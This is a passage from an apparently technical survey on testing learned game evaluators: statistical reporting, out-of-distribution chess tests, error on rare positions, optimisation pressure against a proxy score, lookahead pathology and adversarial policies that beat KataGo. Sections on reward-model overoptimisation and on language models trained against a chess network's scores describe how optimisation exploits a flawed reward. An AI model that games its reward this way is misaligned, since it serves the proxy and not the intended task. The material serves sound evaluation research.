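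- pairwise accuracy and mean score gap in each band of reference gaps, with the same figures for the longer search;
- the overall slope and correlation of the gaps, and mean absolute error if the evaluator will be used inside a search;
- tau, if at all, with the formula used and the share of tied pairs;
- 95 percent confidence intervals that treat each game as a unit.

The intervals should treat each game as a unit because a model that misjudges one position is likely to misjudge its neighbours in the same game. A simple way to do this is the bootstrap. The researcher draws whole games at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample has as many games as the original, then recalculates every measure. After repeating this several thousand times, the researcher reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results for each measure.

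Ruoss and colleagues tested top-move agreement on 62,561 positions from about 1,000 games. If all the positions were independent, the margin of error on a top-1 agreement of 63 percent would be 0.4 percentage points. A correlation of only 0.05 between results from the same game would roughly double it, to about 0.8 points.

A bootstrap comparison of two models should use the same games for both in each sample, so that hard games affect them equally. Press and Golubev took one starting position from each game and kept all models' results for that position together when resampling. Their method for finding motifs raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score by 4.2 percentage points over direct prompting, but the interval ran from −0.4 to 8.8, so this gain could be due to chance.

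## Testing the model on unfamiliar positions

A test set drawn from the same kind of games as the training data shows how a model performs on familiar positions. The same model may do much worse in a chess variant, with an unusual balance of material, or after a weak player's odd moves. Researchers can check this by measuring the model's agreement with the engine separately for several kinds of position.

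### Designing the test

A regime should be defined by a rule that a program can apply to any position without running the model, such as "one side has three or more queens". The researcher uses the rule first to remove matching positions from the training data, and then to collect matching positions for the test. Even rare positions have to be removed, because half a percent of ChessBench is still more than 2.5 million positions.

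The average error on positions selected for the model's errors is easy to misread, because it does not measure how common such errors are. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) made a trained Connect Four program play its least favoured moves against itself for 100,000 games. They collected 52,768 endgame positions, keeping only those with an error above 1. The program's average squared error on these positions was 2.36, where the largest possible error is 4.

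An agreement rate also needs two comparisons from the same regime. A random legal move will often match the reference if there are few legal moves. A second reference, such as another version of the engine, shows how much agreement is realistic. If the model matches the reference on a share *a* of positions, a random move on a share *r* and the second reference on a share *c*, then the model achieves

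(a − r) / (c − r)

of the agreement that is realistically available above chance. Both *r* and *c* can change a lot from one regime to another.

### A chess network that never saw extra pieces

Mészáros and colleagues removed two kinds of position from ChessBench that only pawn promotion can produce: those where a side has more pieces of some type than it starts with, such as three queens, and those where a side has two bishops on squares of the same colour. The filter removed about 2.5 million positions but left many with a promoted piece, since a new queen that replaces a captured one gives a normal set of pieces.

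They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish 16's best move. The network could choose illegal moves, so they measured both whether its choice was legal and whether it matched Stockfish 17's. Besides the two kinds of position they had removed, they tested it on starting positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces behind the pawns. They also tested it on artificial boards where White has a king, 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights against a lone king.

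| Positions | Legal move | Stockfish's top move | In Stockfish's top ten | Top move by random choice (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% | 6% |
| More pieces than normal | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% | 15% or more |
| Two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% | 17% or more |
| Chess960 starts | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% | 5% |
| Knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% | 1.5% |
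| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% | 5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% | 5% |

The network applied the rules well on boards unlike any in its training data. It chooses among 1,968 outputs, so a random output would be legal only about 3 percent of the time even on the knight-and-rook boards, where White has dozens of moves. In the puzzles of the removed kinds, it made four illegal moves, all with a pinned piece (one that cannot move because it shields its king from check). It correctly handled the other 338 puzzles with a pinned piece.

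Agreement with Stockfish fell much further, from 56 to 30 percent, and this drop understates the loss because a random move is more likely to match Stockfish on the boards with extra pieces. Mészáros and colleagues did not report a random baseline, but most of it can be calculated from their counts of boards with at least 3, 5 and 10 legal moves. Of the 1,000 boards with extra pieces, 181 have only one or two legal moves, so a random move matches Stockfish at least half the time on those. With the other boards included, a random move matches about 15 percent of the time, compared with about 6 percent on ordinary positions.

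The second reference, agreement between two Stockfish versions, is available only for ordinary positions. Stockfish 17 matched the older Stockfish labels on about 63 percent of them, so the network achieved roughly (56 − 6)/(63 − 6), or 88 percent, of the available agreement. Mészáros and colleagues did not compare the two versions on the ordinary boards with extra pieces. For the network to reach 88 percent there too, the versions would have to agree on only about 33 percent of those boards. Agreement that low seems unlikely because nearly half of the boards have fewer than ten legal moves, so the network probably did get worse.

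It is unclear how much worse the network plays on these boards, because a player with three queens may have many winning moves and the test counts only Stockfish's choice as correct. The problem is probably most severe on the knight-and-rook boards. On an empty board, a knight has 5.25 moves on average and a rook has 14. Allowing for pieces that block each other, White has roughly 65 legal moves, so a random choice would be among Stockfish's top ten about 15 percent of the time. The network scored 13.8 percent, which is no better than chance. But with so much extra material, most of White's moves probably still win. Measuring regret in win percentage, or letting the network play the positions out, would show whether it had failed.

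Artificial boards also change which skill the test measures. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) placed pieces at random to get as far as possible from the training data. It points out that familiar patterns in chess come mainly from pawn structures, so positions that test strategy nearly always resemble known games. Random positions therefore mostly test calculation and knowledge of the rules. A model that fails on them may still judge an unfamiliar but natural middlegame well.

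### Starting positions and puzzles

The network's top-1 figure on Chess960 is one of the lowest in the table, but its top-10 figure is one of the higher ones. This can happen because a player has only about 20 legal moves at the start of a game. Mészáros and colleagues reduce this to 12 effective moves, because both the network and Stockfish usually advance a pawn two squares or move a knight. If Stockfish's top ten all came from those 12, a random choice among them would succeed 83 percent of the time, so the network's top-10 figure of 88.8 percent is weak evidence of skill.

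The counts of opening moves allow a stricter test of the top-1 figure. The network pushed the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares in 695 of the 959 positions, while Stockfish did so in 267. The network was evidently applying patterns learned from standard chess. Always pushing the d-pawn two squares would match Stockfish's move in 15.6 percent of positions. The network matched it in 22.7 percent, about 7 points more, so it did adjust to the arrangement of the pieces, but much less than a comparison with a random move would suggest.

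Puzzles have the opposite bias because they normally have only one good move. The network matched Stockfish's top move in 67.7 percent of puzzles of the removed kinds and 70.5 percent of ordinary ones. It completely solved 54.7 percent of the removed kinds and 58.8 percent of the ordinary ones. With 1,000 puzzles in each set, neither difference is clearly larger than chance would produce.

Extra pieces hardly affected the network in puzzles but appeared to halve its agreement in ordinary positions. This must be partly because an ordinary position can have many equally good moves or only one legal move, while a puzzle has a clear answer. A fair comparison would match puzzles and ordinary positions by number of legal moves, phase of the game and the gap between the reference engine's scores for the best two moves.

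### Whole games in standard chess, Chess960 and Horde

A full game tests a model more than a single move does, since one blunder can undo many good decisions. Mészáros and colleagues entered the network in tournaments against Stockfish's five weakest skill levels, 0 to 4, which add noise to the search. Each pair of players played 100 games. The network also played against people and programs on Lichess.

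| | Standard | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place among six players | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Tournament score | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Legal moves | 99.9% | 99.4% | 96.0% |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Share of Lichess players rated lower | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |

The fall from 61 percent in standard chess to 36 percent in Chess960 corresponds to about 180 Elo if the opponents are equally strong in both variants. The first few moves alone probably don't explain it, because full-strength Stockfish played the first ten moves for both sides in the Chess960 games, so the network took over from positions that had already developed.

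On Lichess, the network's standard and Chess960 ratings were almost equal. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Chess960 handicaps both sides because people, like the network, rely on memorised openings and patterns. Stockfish, by contrast, searches in the same way whatever the starting position. In Chess960, the network's opponents had an average rating of 2041 and 57 percent of its games were against people, compared with 1572 and 14 percent in standard chess. Because the opponents differed and the two ratings are on separate scales, the comparison can't show whether the network is weaker at Chess960.

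Horde is a more drastic change. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network played against Fairy-Stockfish, a version of Stockfish for chess variants, and won 32 of 100 games against its weakest setting. Some of what the network had learned was therefore still useful, but a random player would have been a helpful comparison.

Mészáros and colleagues argue that the network adapted better to Black's new goal than to playing with 36 pawns. They report that it won 76 games as Black and 31 as White, out of 250 each. But in their table, 76 is the total for both colours, and the network won 45 games as Black. Black won 58 percent of all games in the tournament, so the network's better results as Black are about what one would expect from Black's advantage and are no evidence that it had learned the new goal.

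### Recalling a position or working it out

Removing a type of position from the training data does not rule out recall, since the nearest remaining position may have the same best move. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tests for recall by comparing its model with a program that simply copies. The model is an image generator trained on up to three million chess puzzles to mark the next move on a picture of the board. The researchers tested it on 10,000 puzzles from games not used in training.

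The model found the right move in 56.0 percent of the puzzles. Copying the move from the most similar training position worked in 18.6 percent, taking a majority vote of the 16 most similar positions in 27.0 percent, and choosing a random legal move in 5.5 percent. A researcher who compared the model only with random moves would therefore have credited it with a good deal of accuracy that copying could achieve.

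Razlighi and colleagues then tested only the puzzles that differed from the nearest training position on 13 to 16 squares. The score from copying fell by more than half, to 8.7 percent, while the model's score fell to 50.4 percent, so the model evidently did more than recall similar positions. The random baseline also fell, to 4.0 percent, which suggests that these positions have more legal moves and are somewhat harder regardless of familiarity.

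Another test changed a single piece on each board. When the best move stayed the same, the model kept that move 82.3 percent of the time. When the best move changed, the model found the new one in 39.5 percent of cases and repeated the old one in 35.3 percent. Copying found the new move in only 6.7 percent of cases. The test is demanding because the two boards look almost identical, so a model that has learned only the general look of a position will give the same answer to both.

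The symmetry tests were less informative. Swapping the colours changed the model's accuracy by about 1 point and mirroring the board changed it by about 2, but the copying program's accuracy was almost as stable. Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change, so a symmetry test should count how often the model gives corresponding moves on the original and transformed boards.

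### Unfamiliar positions with exact values

An engine may be less reliable on unfamiliar positions too, so when the network disagrees with it, either could be wrong. Tablebases give exact values for some of the positions that Mészáros and colleagues removed, such as king and three knights against king and rook. A test on these endings would show whether the network is wrong when it disagrees with Stockfish.

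The exact values need checking as well, because a bug in the solver would look like an error by the network. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes such a check for two chess endgames. The project computed its own tables, which shared no code or data with the network. It compared the number of positions with an independent computation, and the longest forced mate with a figure from a 1970 doctoral thesis. The paper also notes that a network can represent a finite game exactly by storing one entry per position. A perfect score is therefore evidence of generalisation only if some of the positions were absent from training.

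Noughts and crosses is small enough to check completely. Grupen and colleagues trained AlphaZero on it and played 1,000 games against a perfect opponent with each of five random seeds. The program soon learned to play optimally. They then compared its estimated value for every legal position with the exact value, counting a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. In about 4 percent of positions the squared error was above 3, so the network had confidently predicted a win in a lost position or a loss in a won one.

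The errors were largest on positions that the program had visited rarely or never during training. Grupen and colleagues report an average error of 1.44 on new positions. If this is a plain average of squared errors, the program did worse than it would have by predicting a draw for every position, which gives a squared error of at most 1.

The program still played well because its search and move probabilities made up for the bad values. In one example from Grupen and colleagues, the network gives the winning move a high probability but predicts a loss. In a control experiment, they started the training games from random legal positions, and nearly all the large errors disappeared. The network could therefore represent the right values, but ordinary self-play had not included enough of these positions.

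### Error by visit frequency

In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) studied the same effect in larger games. They found that a position's visit count in AlphaZero's games is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, where n is the position's rank by frequency and α is between about 0.8 and 1. If α is 1 and there are a million different positions, the 1,000 most common account for about half of all visits. An average over visits is therefore a poor measure of the model's performance on the other 999,000.

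In Connect Four, the network's value error rose steadily as positions became rarer, whether measured against the results of its own games or against exact values from a solver. The solver took far less time on the rare positions because they tend to come later in the game and have fewer continuations. So the network was most accurate on the positions that are hardest to solve, because they had come up most often in its training.

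A researcher can measure this for any learned evaluator by counting how often each test position occurs in the training data and reporting the error separately for, say, 0, 1, 2 to 10 and more than 10 occurrences. Each distinct position should count once. The researcher should also report the game phase and number of legal moves for each group, because both change with frequency.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, compared AlphaZero's choices in complete games of Connect Four and Chomp with its choices in positions reached by random legal moves. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square of a rectangular grid, along with everything below and to the right of it, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. One version of AlphaZero learned by self-play alone, and the other trained with an extra loss term that rewarded a solver's best moves. The table shows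 how often each version chose one of the solver's best moves.

| Game | Self-play: full games | Self-play: sampled positions | With solver labels: full games | With solver labels: sampled positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 33 of 56 | 84.9% | 43 of 56 |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 60.9% | 17 of 34 | 94.8% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47.4% | 14 of 35 | 100% | 29 of 35 |

On the 10 × 11 Chomp board, the version trained on solver labels chose a winning move all 793 times one was available in its own games. On positions reached by random moves, it was right in 29 of 35 cases (82.9 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 67 to 92 percent). Kong and colleagues suggest that perfect play covers only a narrow range of positions, which leaves the network unprepared for others. The 9 × 10 board doesn't show this pattern, however, since the network made mistakes in full games but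 none on the 34 sampled positions.

The standard behind the Connect Four figures is stricter than it looks. The solver scores faster wins higher, so a move that wins more slowly apparently counts as a mismatch. But some mismatches were real errors. The self-play version usually departed from the solver's choice within the first two half-moves, and any first move outside the centre column gives up the win.

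### Value error and regret

A network with inaccurate values can still choose good moves, so *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) measures both value error and regret. It measures them against exact solvers for Connect Four and for 7 × 7 Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board.

One study compared AlphaZero with approximate value iteration, a simpler method that needs no tree search. In the simpler method, the network plays itself, making a random move 30 percent of the time and otherwise choosing the move its own values favour. The training target for a position is the best value the network currently assigns to any position one move ahead, with the sign reversed because the opponent is then to move, whereas AlphaZero's target is the final result of the game.

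For Connect Four, Boige and colleagues built two test sets of 1,500 positions. The first came from uniformly random play, which reaches positions that no competent player would. The second came from a perfect solver playing itself with occasional random moves, so its positions are closer to real games. They divided each set into six groups by the number of moves already played and the number remaining. Without this step, the random set would have been mostly early positions, because random games tend to end quickly.

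Value iteration gave more accurate values than AlphaZero in both games, even when AlphaZero ran 512 simulations per move. In each Connect Four group, its errors were lower or similar. Value iteration made 30 percent of its training moves at random, which may have helped it on the random set by exposing the network to more unusual positions. This is one reason to report results on the near-optimal set too.

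The advantage in regret was smaller. In Hex, the simpler method had lower regret than every version of AlphaZero and won the direct match by 0.38 ± 0.09, on a scale from −1 to 1. In Connect Four, its regret was close to that of the strongest versions, and it lost the match by 0.09 ± 0.04. AlphaZero had 512 network evaluations per move in these matches, while the simpler method had at most 7 in Connect Four and 49 in Hex.

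To separate the effect of the values from that of the search, Boige and colleagues kept AlphaZero's search and move probabilities but replaced its values with those from value iteration. The combined program gave up a won or drawn game less often against the perfect solver. More accurate values therefore help when everything else stays the same, but value error is a poor predictor of which program will win when the two search differently.

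### When a larger network gets worse

A larger network can be worse at evaluating some positions. Neumann and Gros found this in Oware, a game in which players capture seeds until few remain. The Elo of their AlphaZero programs rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The larger networks predicted results better from late positions but worse from early ones.

The way each game develops helps to explain this. In Connect Four the number of possible positions keeps growing as the board fills, so each late position is rare. In Oware the board empties and many games end in the same few arrangements, so some late positions are very common. These positions are also easy, since a search can play them out, so a network that improves on them at the expense of the opening reduces its error where accuracy hardly matters.

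Neumann and Gros propose that the largest networks forgot what they had learned. During training, the largest network's error on early positions fell, levelled off and then rose, while its error on late positions kept falling. As the program's play improves, the typical result from an early position changes, but the result of a nearly finished game stays the same. The network may therefore have kept the stable late values and lost the early ones. This remains a hypothesis, and leaving late positions out of the training data did not solve the problem.

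The measurement is also limited because it compared the networks with game results instead of the exact values used in the Connect Four test. It left out positions that occurred only once, which make up most of the positions in training. Still, it showed a split between early and late positions that an overall average would have hidden, so a comparison of network sizes needs separate figures for each phase.

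### From self-play to imitation

Some of the small-game networks' problems come from learning by self-play. In the Connect Four games of Kong and colleagues' self-play version, the solver scored 814 positions as lost, but the losing player went on to win from 117 of them because the opponent failed to take advantage. Each of those results is a wrong training label. An engine's labels do not depend on how well the network plays. They also stay the same throughout training, so the kind of forgetting that Neumann and Gros suspect in Oware should be less of a danger for an imitator.

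The coverage problem does carry over, because no training target, whatever its source, corrects a network on positions unlike those in its data. In imitation studies, Ruoss and colleagues' network matched Stockfish less often when its training data repeated common positions as often as real games do, and Mészáros and colleagues' network kept playing its standard chess openings when the pieces started on different squares. Kong and colleagues' solver-trained version, a partial case of imitation, was still unreliable outside its own games on the larger Chomp board, even with exact labels.

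A network inside a search is especially likely to evaluate rare positions, because the search tries bad moves, and the positions that follow them seldom appear in games between competent players. The search can hide some of the network's errors, as it did for AlphaZero in noughts and crosses, but when a network picks moves by itself, those errors can directly affect its choice.

One advantage of imitation is that an engine can label any legal position, so a researcher can add positions from random moves, weak players or unusual material to the training data. Measuring the benefit in Connect Four would take little compute. A researcher could train two networks on exact values for the same number of positions, one using only positions from near-optimal games and the other using a mixture of near-optimal and random play. Testing both on held-out positions of each kind would show how much the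 added variety reduces error on positions from random play, and whether it increases error on those from near-optimal games.

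## Testing the model when something optimises against it

A model's errors on rare positions do little harm as long as those positions stay rare, but an optimiser can make them common. A program that picks the highest-scored move tends to pick moves that the model overrates. A deep search, an opponent or a training run can exploit such errors far more thoroughly. A model may therefore agree well with its reference on a fixed test set and still fail in use.

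### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose n moves all have a true win percentage of 50, and the evaluator's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. Each move's score is right on average, but the highest score is too high on average because it belongs to the move with the highest error. The average overestimate is 5m points, where m is the average highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution.

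| Equally good moves | m | Average overestimate of the top move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 5.8 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 points |
| 30 | 2.04 | 10.2 points |

All the moves are equally good here, so playing the top-scored one does no harm. But its inflated score can still mislead a search that values each position by its best-scored move. A position with 30 equally good moves would look 4.4 points better than one with five, so the search would favour positions with more moves.

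When the moves differ in value, errors can also lead the evaluator to choose a worse move. If one move is worth 60 and the others 50, with the same errors, an evaluator facing four weaker moves picks one of them 21 percent of the time, for an average regret of 2.1 points. With 29 weaker moves, it chooses wrongly 51 percent of the time, and the average regret rises to 5.1 points.

Scoring more candidates can improve the result even though the overestimate grows. Suppose the candidates' true values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 5. On average, the best-scored of five candidates looks 13.0 points better than the mean and is actually 10.4 points better. The best-scored of 30 looks 22.8 points better and is actually 18.3 points better. A fifth of the apparent gain is false in both cases.

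Rare, large errors can reverse this. Suppose a program can generate any number of candidate lines of play, whose true values are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The evaluator scores every line correctly except for one in a thousand, which is worth 0 but gets a score of 100.

| Candidates | Average score of the chosen line | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
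| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 66 | 65 |
| 30 | 71 | 68 |
| 100 | 77 | 68 |
| 1,000 | 94 | 30 |

This evaluator's mean absolute error on random lines is 0.1 points, so it would look nearly perfect in an ordinary test. With 1,000 candidates, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one is a bad line, and whenever there is one, the program chooses it.

Some errors do no harm under any amount of selection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a score that is too high by the same constant for every option, which leaves the ranking correct.

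### Raising the pressure in steps

These cases suggest a test in which the researcher lets something choose options by the model's score, increases the pressure level by level, and plots the model's average score for the chosen options alongside the reference's average score for the same options. The levels could be 1, 2, 4, 8 or more candidates for selection, doublings of the node limit for search, and copies of the player saved later and later in training. Every level should use the same starting positions.

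The reference engine should score the chosen options with a larger search budget than it used for the training labels, so that it doesn't repeat errors the model learned from those labels. Both curves should use win percentage.

If both curves rise together, the extra optimisation is safe so far. If the gap between them widens while the reference's curve still rises, the model's scores have become less reliable but its choices are still improving. If the model's curve rises while the reference's falls, the model has failed as a proxy. The peak of the reference's curve shows how much optimisation can be applied in that setting before the model's choices get worse.

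The design comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who studied language models. They optimised against learned reward models using reinforcement learning and best-of-n, in which a model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. As Wahi summarises the familiar pattern, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality first improves and then declines.

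They measured true quality with another model, which they called the "gold" reward model, and trained the models under test on its labels. A falling gold score was therefore direct evidence that one model had moved away from another, but only indirect evidence that the answers had got worse. A game engine has the same role for a model trained on its scores, but tablebases and solved games can also be used to check whether the engine is right.

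Later work changed the expected shape of the curve. Wahi reports that in 2025 Khalaf and colleagues described four possible outcomes of selection: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. A test that stops at 16 candidates might show only the first part of such a curve.

Comparing selection with training also needs a common measure of pressure. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised player's choices have moved from the original player's. For best-of-n it is at most

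log n − (n − 1)/n

This distance is 1.8 for 16 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000. Wahi warns against treating it as a measure of danger, because a small shift can reach an error close to the original behaviour and a large one can pass through regions where the evaluator is accurate.

### Which reward errors affect training

Selection from a pool depends only on which option has the top score. Training also depends on how often the player already chooses each option. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), Shang, Strauss and colleagues analyse this for policy gradient methods, the family of reinforcement learning methods that most researchers use on language models. In their simplest setting, where each option has its own adjustable score, training changes that score at the rate

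probability of the option × (its reward − the current average reward)

If a player chooses a winning move 1 percent of the time, a decent move 30 percent of the time, and losing moves otherwise, and the correct rewards are 100, 90 and 0, the average reward is 28. The winning move's score rises at a rate of 0.01 × 72 = 0.72, and the decent move's at 0.30 × 62 = 18.6. Training therefore concentrates on the decent move first, and once the player nearly always chooses it, progress towards the winning move becomes extremely slow.

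Now suppose the reward model wrongly gives the decent move 0. The average reward falls to 1, the winning move's score rises at 0.99, and the decent move's falls slightly. The error has helped. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved in this way can be arbitrarily long if the best option starts out rare enough. Their analysis sorts errors as follows:

| Error in the reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
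| A bad option scores higher than the best one | Harmful: training can settle on the bad option |
| A bad but common option scores above average, though below the best | Harmful: training can stall there |
| An option's score is wrong but still below the average | Little or none, unless it is the best option |
| The score is wrong for an option the player hardly ever chooses | Little or none |
| A mediocre but common option scores too low | Can speed up training |

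The fourth row is less certain for long training runs, because the proof requires the option's starting probability to be below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time. An error that is harmless after a short run may therefore become harmful if training continues. The theory also assumes a single input and exact gradients, though experiments with real language models support parts of it.

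In one of these experiments, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They tried a version of ranking accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error if all the worse answers score below the player's current average. This version was usually better than plain accuracy at predicting which reward model would produce the most improvement, but its correlation with the improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They mainly measured improvement with a reward model, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did. A chess version of the experiment could use an engine instead.

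No fixed set of moves is a complete test of a reward model. The test should include moves sampled from the player that will train on the model, and the researcher should repeat the test as that player changes.

### When deeper search chooses worse moves

Minimax search is also a form of selection. It takes the highest score when White is to move and the lowest when Black is, so it tends to select errors that favour the side to move. Suppose White has 30 moves, all of which lose, and the evaluator mistakes 5 percent of lost positions for wins. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one move looks winning is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79 percent, compared with a 5 percent chance of error if it scored the original position directly.

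In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl studied artificial games in which such errors outweigh the benefits of looking ahead, so deeper search leads to worse moves. This is called lookahead pathology. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson, 2013, but dating from the 1980s) describes Pearl's example, board splitting. The board is a square grid filled at random with ones and zeros. One player cuts it vertically into equal parts and keeps one, the other cuts that part horizontally and keeps one, and so on until a single square decides the winner. Counting the ones is a fairly accurate evaluation, and it gets more accurate as the board shrinks. Yet in large enough games, a minimax search that uses this count chooses worse moves when it looks further ahead.

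Abramson tested one of Pearl's explanations for why chess programs escape this pathology. Pearl argued that chess searches often reach "traps", positions where the game ends early and whose values are therefore exact. A deeper search finds more traps, which makes up for the extra noise. Abramson therefore changed the board-splitting evaluation to recognise some forced wins, such as a complete row of ones. The pathology disappeared in every case where the plain count had shown it. This result fits Pearl's explanation, but the evidence is limited to 100 games for each search depth, and the new evaluation favoured one of the players.

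Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, summarise a later account by Nau and co-authors, who found the effect strongest under three conditions:

- each position has many possible moves;
- neighbouring positions often have unrelated true values;
- the evaluation has few distinct values.

Chess meets the first condition but usually not the other two. Most quiet moves change the position only slightly, so the resulting positions have similar values, and an evaluator that overrates one probably overrates the others too. Nau and co-authors found pathology in certain sub-games of chess, but in ordinary use deeper search helps, as it did for Stockfish 17 in the puzzle tests by Mészáros and colleagues.

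Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for the same effect in Monte Carlo tree search, which averages the values of many lines instead of taking the best. They generated games in which one move from a winning position always keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a probability called the "critical rate". At a rate of 1, more search made the program's choices worse under every setting they tried. At 0.9, it did so mainly when positions had many moves and the search explored widely. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

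Averaging can cause this even if every evaluation is correct. In a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, all the positions two plies from the start are wins if reached through the right move, and half are wins if reached through the wrong one. At four plies the shares are 75 and 62.5 percent, and at six plies they are 69 and 66 percent. If a search spread its effort evenly over all lines, the two moves' averages would get closer as it went deeper, making the moves harder to tell apart. Real programs avoid much of this by concentrating on the promising lines.

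Nguyen and Ramanujan also estimated critical rates in chess by having Stockfish 13 search positions to a depth of 20 plies. The rate was above 0.9 in about 40 to 50 percent of the positions they sampled. These rates may be inflated, because the estimates count any positive score as a win and any negative score as a loss. A move that changes the score from +5 to −5 centipawns would therefore count as losing a won game, although both positions are probably drawn. They did not test whether deeper search makes chess programs choose worse moves.

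A researcher can test whether a search amplifies a learned evaluator's errors by running it on tablebase positions, without access to the tablebase, at 100, 200, 400 nodes and so on. The researcher then plots the average regret against the node limit. If regret rises with the limit, the search is amplifying the errors. Results from simple endings may not carry over to middlegames, so it is worth running a second test on middlegame positions with a strong engine as the reference.

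### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

A search can reach the evaluator's errors by accident, but an opponent can learn where they are. In the best-known demonstration, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by self-play, so the attack does not test an engine imitator, but it shows that ordinary measurements of strength can miss errors that an opponent can find.

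Wang and colleagues trained an "adversary" program only on games against fixed copies of KataGo. It used a modified version of AlphaZero's search, which worked as usual on the adversary's turns but used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's moves. The adversary could therefore plan to exploit mistakes that a good player would not make. Training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary improved.

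The first adversary beat KataGo, playing without search, in 99.9 percent of games after using 0.13 percent of KataGo's training compute. It won by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules, which ended the game. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing until doing so could no longer affect the result, and trained an adversary against it again.

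The second adversary found a more serious weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo then failed to protect from capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It won 95.7 percent when KataGo examined 4,096 positions, or "visits", per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72 percent of games at 10 million visits per move against the version without the passing rule.

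The adversary was not a strong Go player, since human amateurs could beat it. Wang and colleagues count its win over a program as an exploit only if some third player loses to the program but beats the adversary. Otherwise, the adversary might have won just by being better at the game. Human experts also learned the ring attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

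### Defences that worked only against the old attack

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had introduced the first in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions that contained the ring attack. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary.

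The second defence alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. By the end, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. The real test was a new adversary, and both defences failed it:

| Defended program | New attack | Program's visits per move | Games won by the attack |
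|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of defence | Ring, last attacker of the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |

In the "gift" attack, a different trick, KataGo needlessly gave up two stones and then couldn't recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. The separately trained ring attacker used less than 5 percent of the defended program's compute, though it did worse against deeper search. The defences did make KataGo harder to beat at high visit counts.

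The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from how convolutional networks process a board. Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer to professional strength, and ring attacks beat it too. They suggest self-play is a likelier cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may never have to learn how these groups can die.

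If that is right, an imitator trained on an engine's labels for varied positions might avoid the problem, unless the engine itself misjudges such positions. Many engines' evaluations now come indirectly from self-play, as Stockfish's do through Leela. The Go results don't show whether such an imitator would avoid the problem.

After adding training positions to fix a known weakness, the researcher should train a new attacker against the repaired model, because success against the old attacker is weak evidence that the model is robust. For a chess evaluator that plays without search, the attacker could be a small network trained only on games against that evaluator. A strong engine can then identify the move at which the advantage shifted in each game. Playing the attacker against a weak third player can show whether it has found an exploit or just learned to play well.

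### Language models trained on a chess network's scores

A training run can exploit a reward without anyone intending it. Hwang and colleagues used Ruoss and colleagues' largest ChessBench network to reward three language models: Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They trained the models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each position, the language model wrote eight answers, the network scored the chosen moves, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The run covered 19,200 positions once, in 150 steps.

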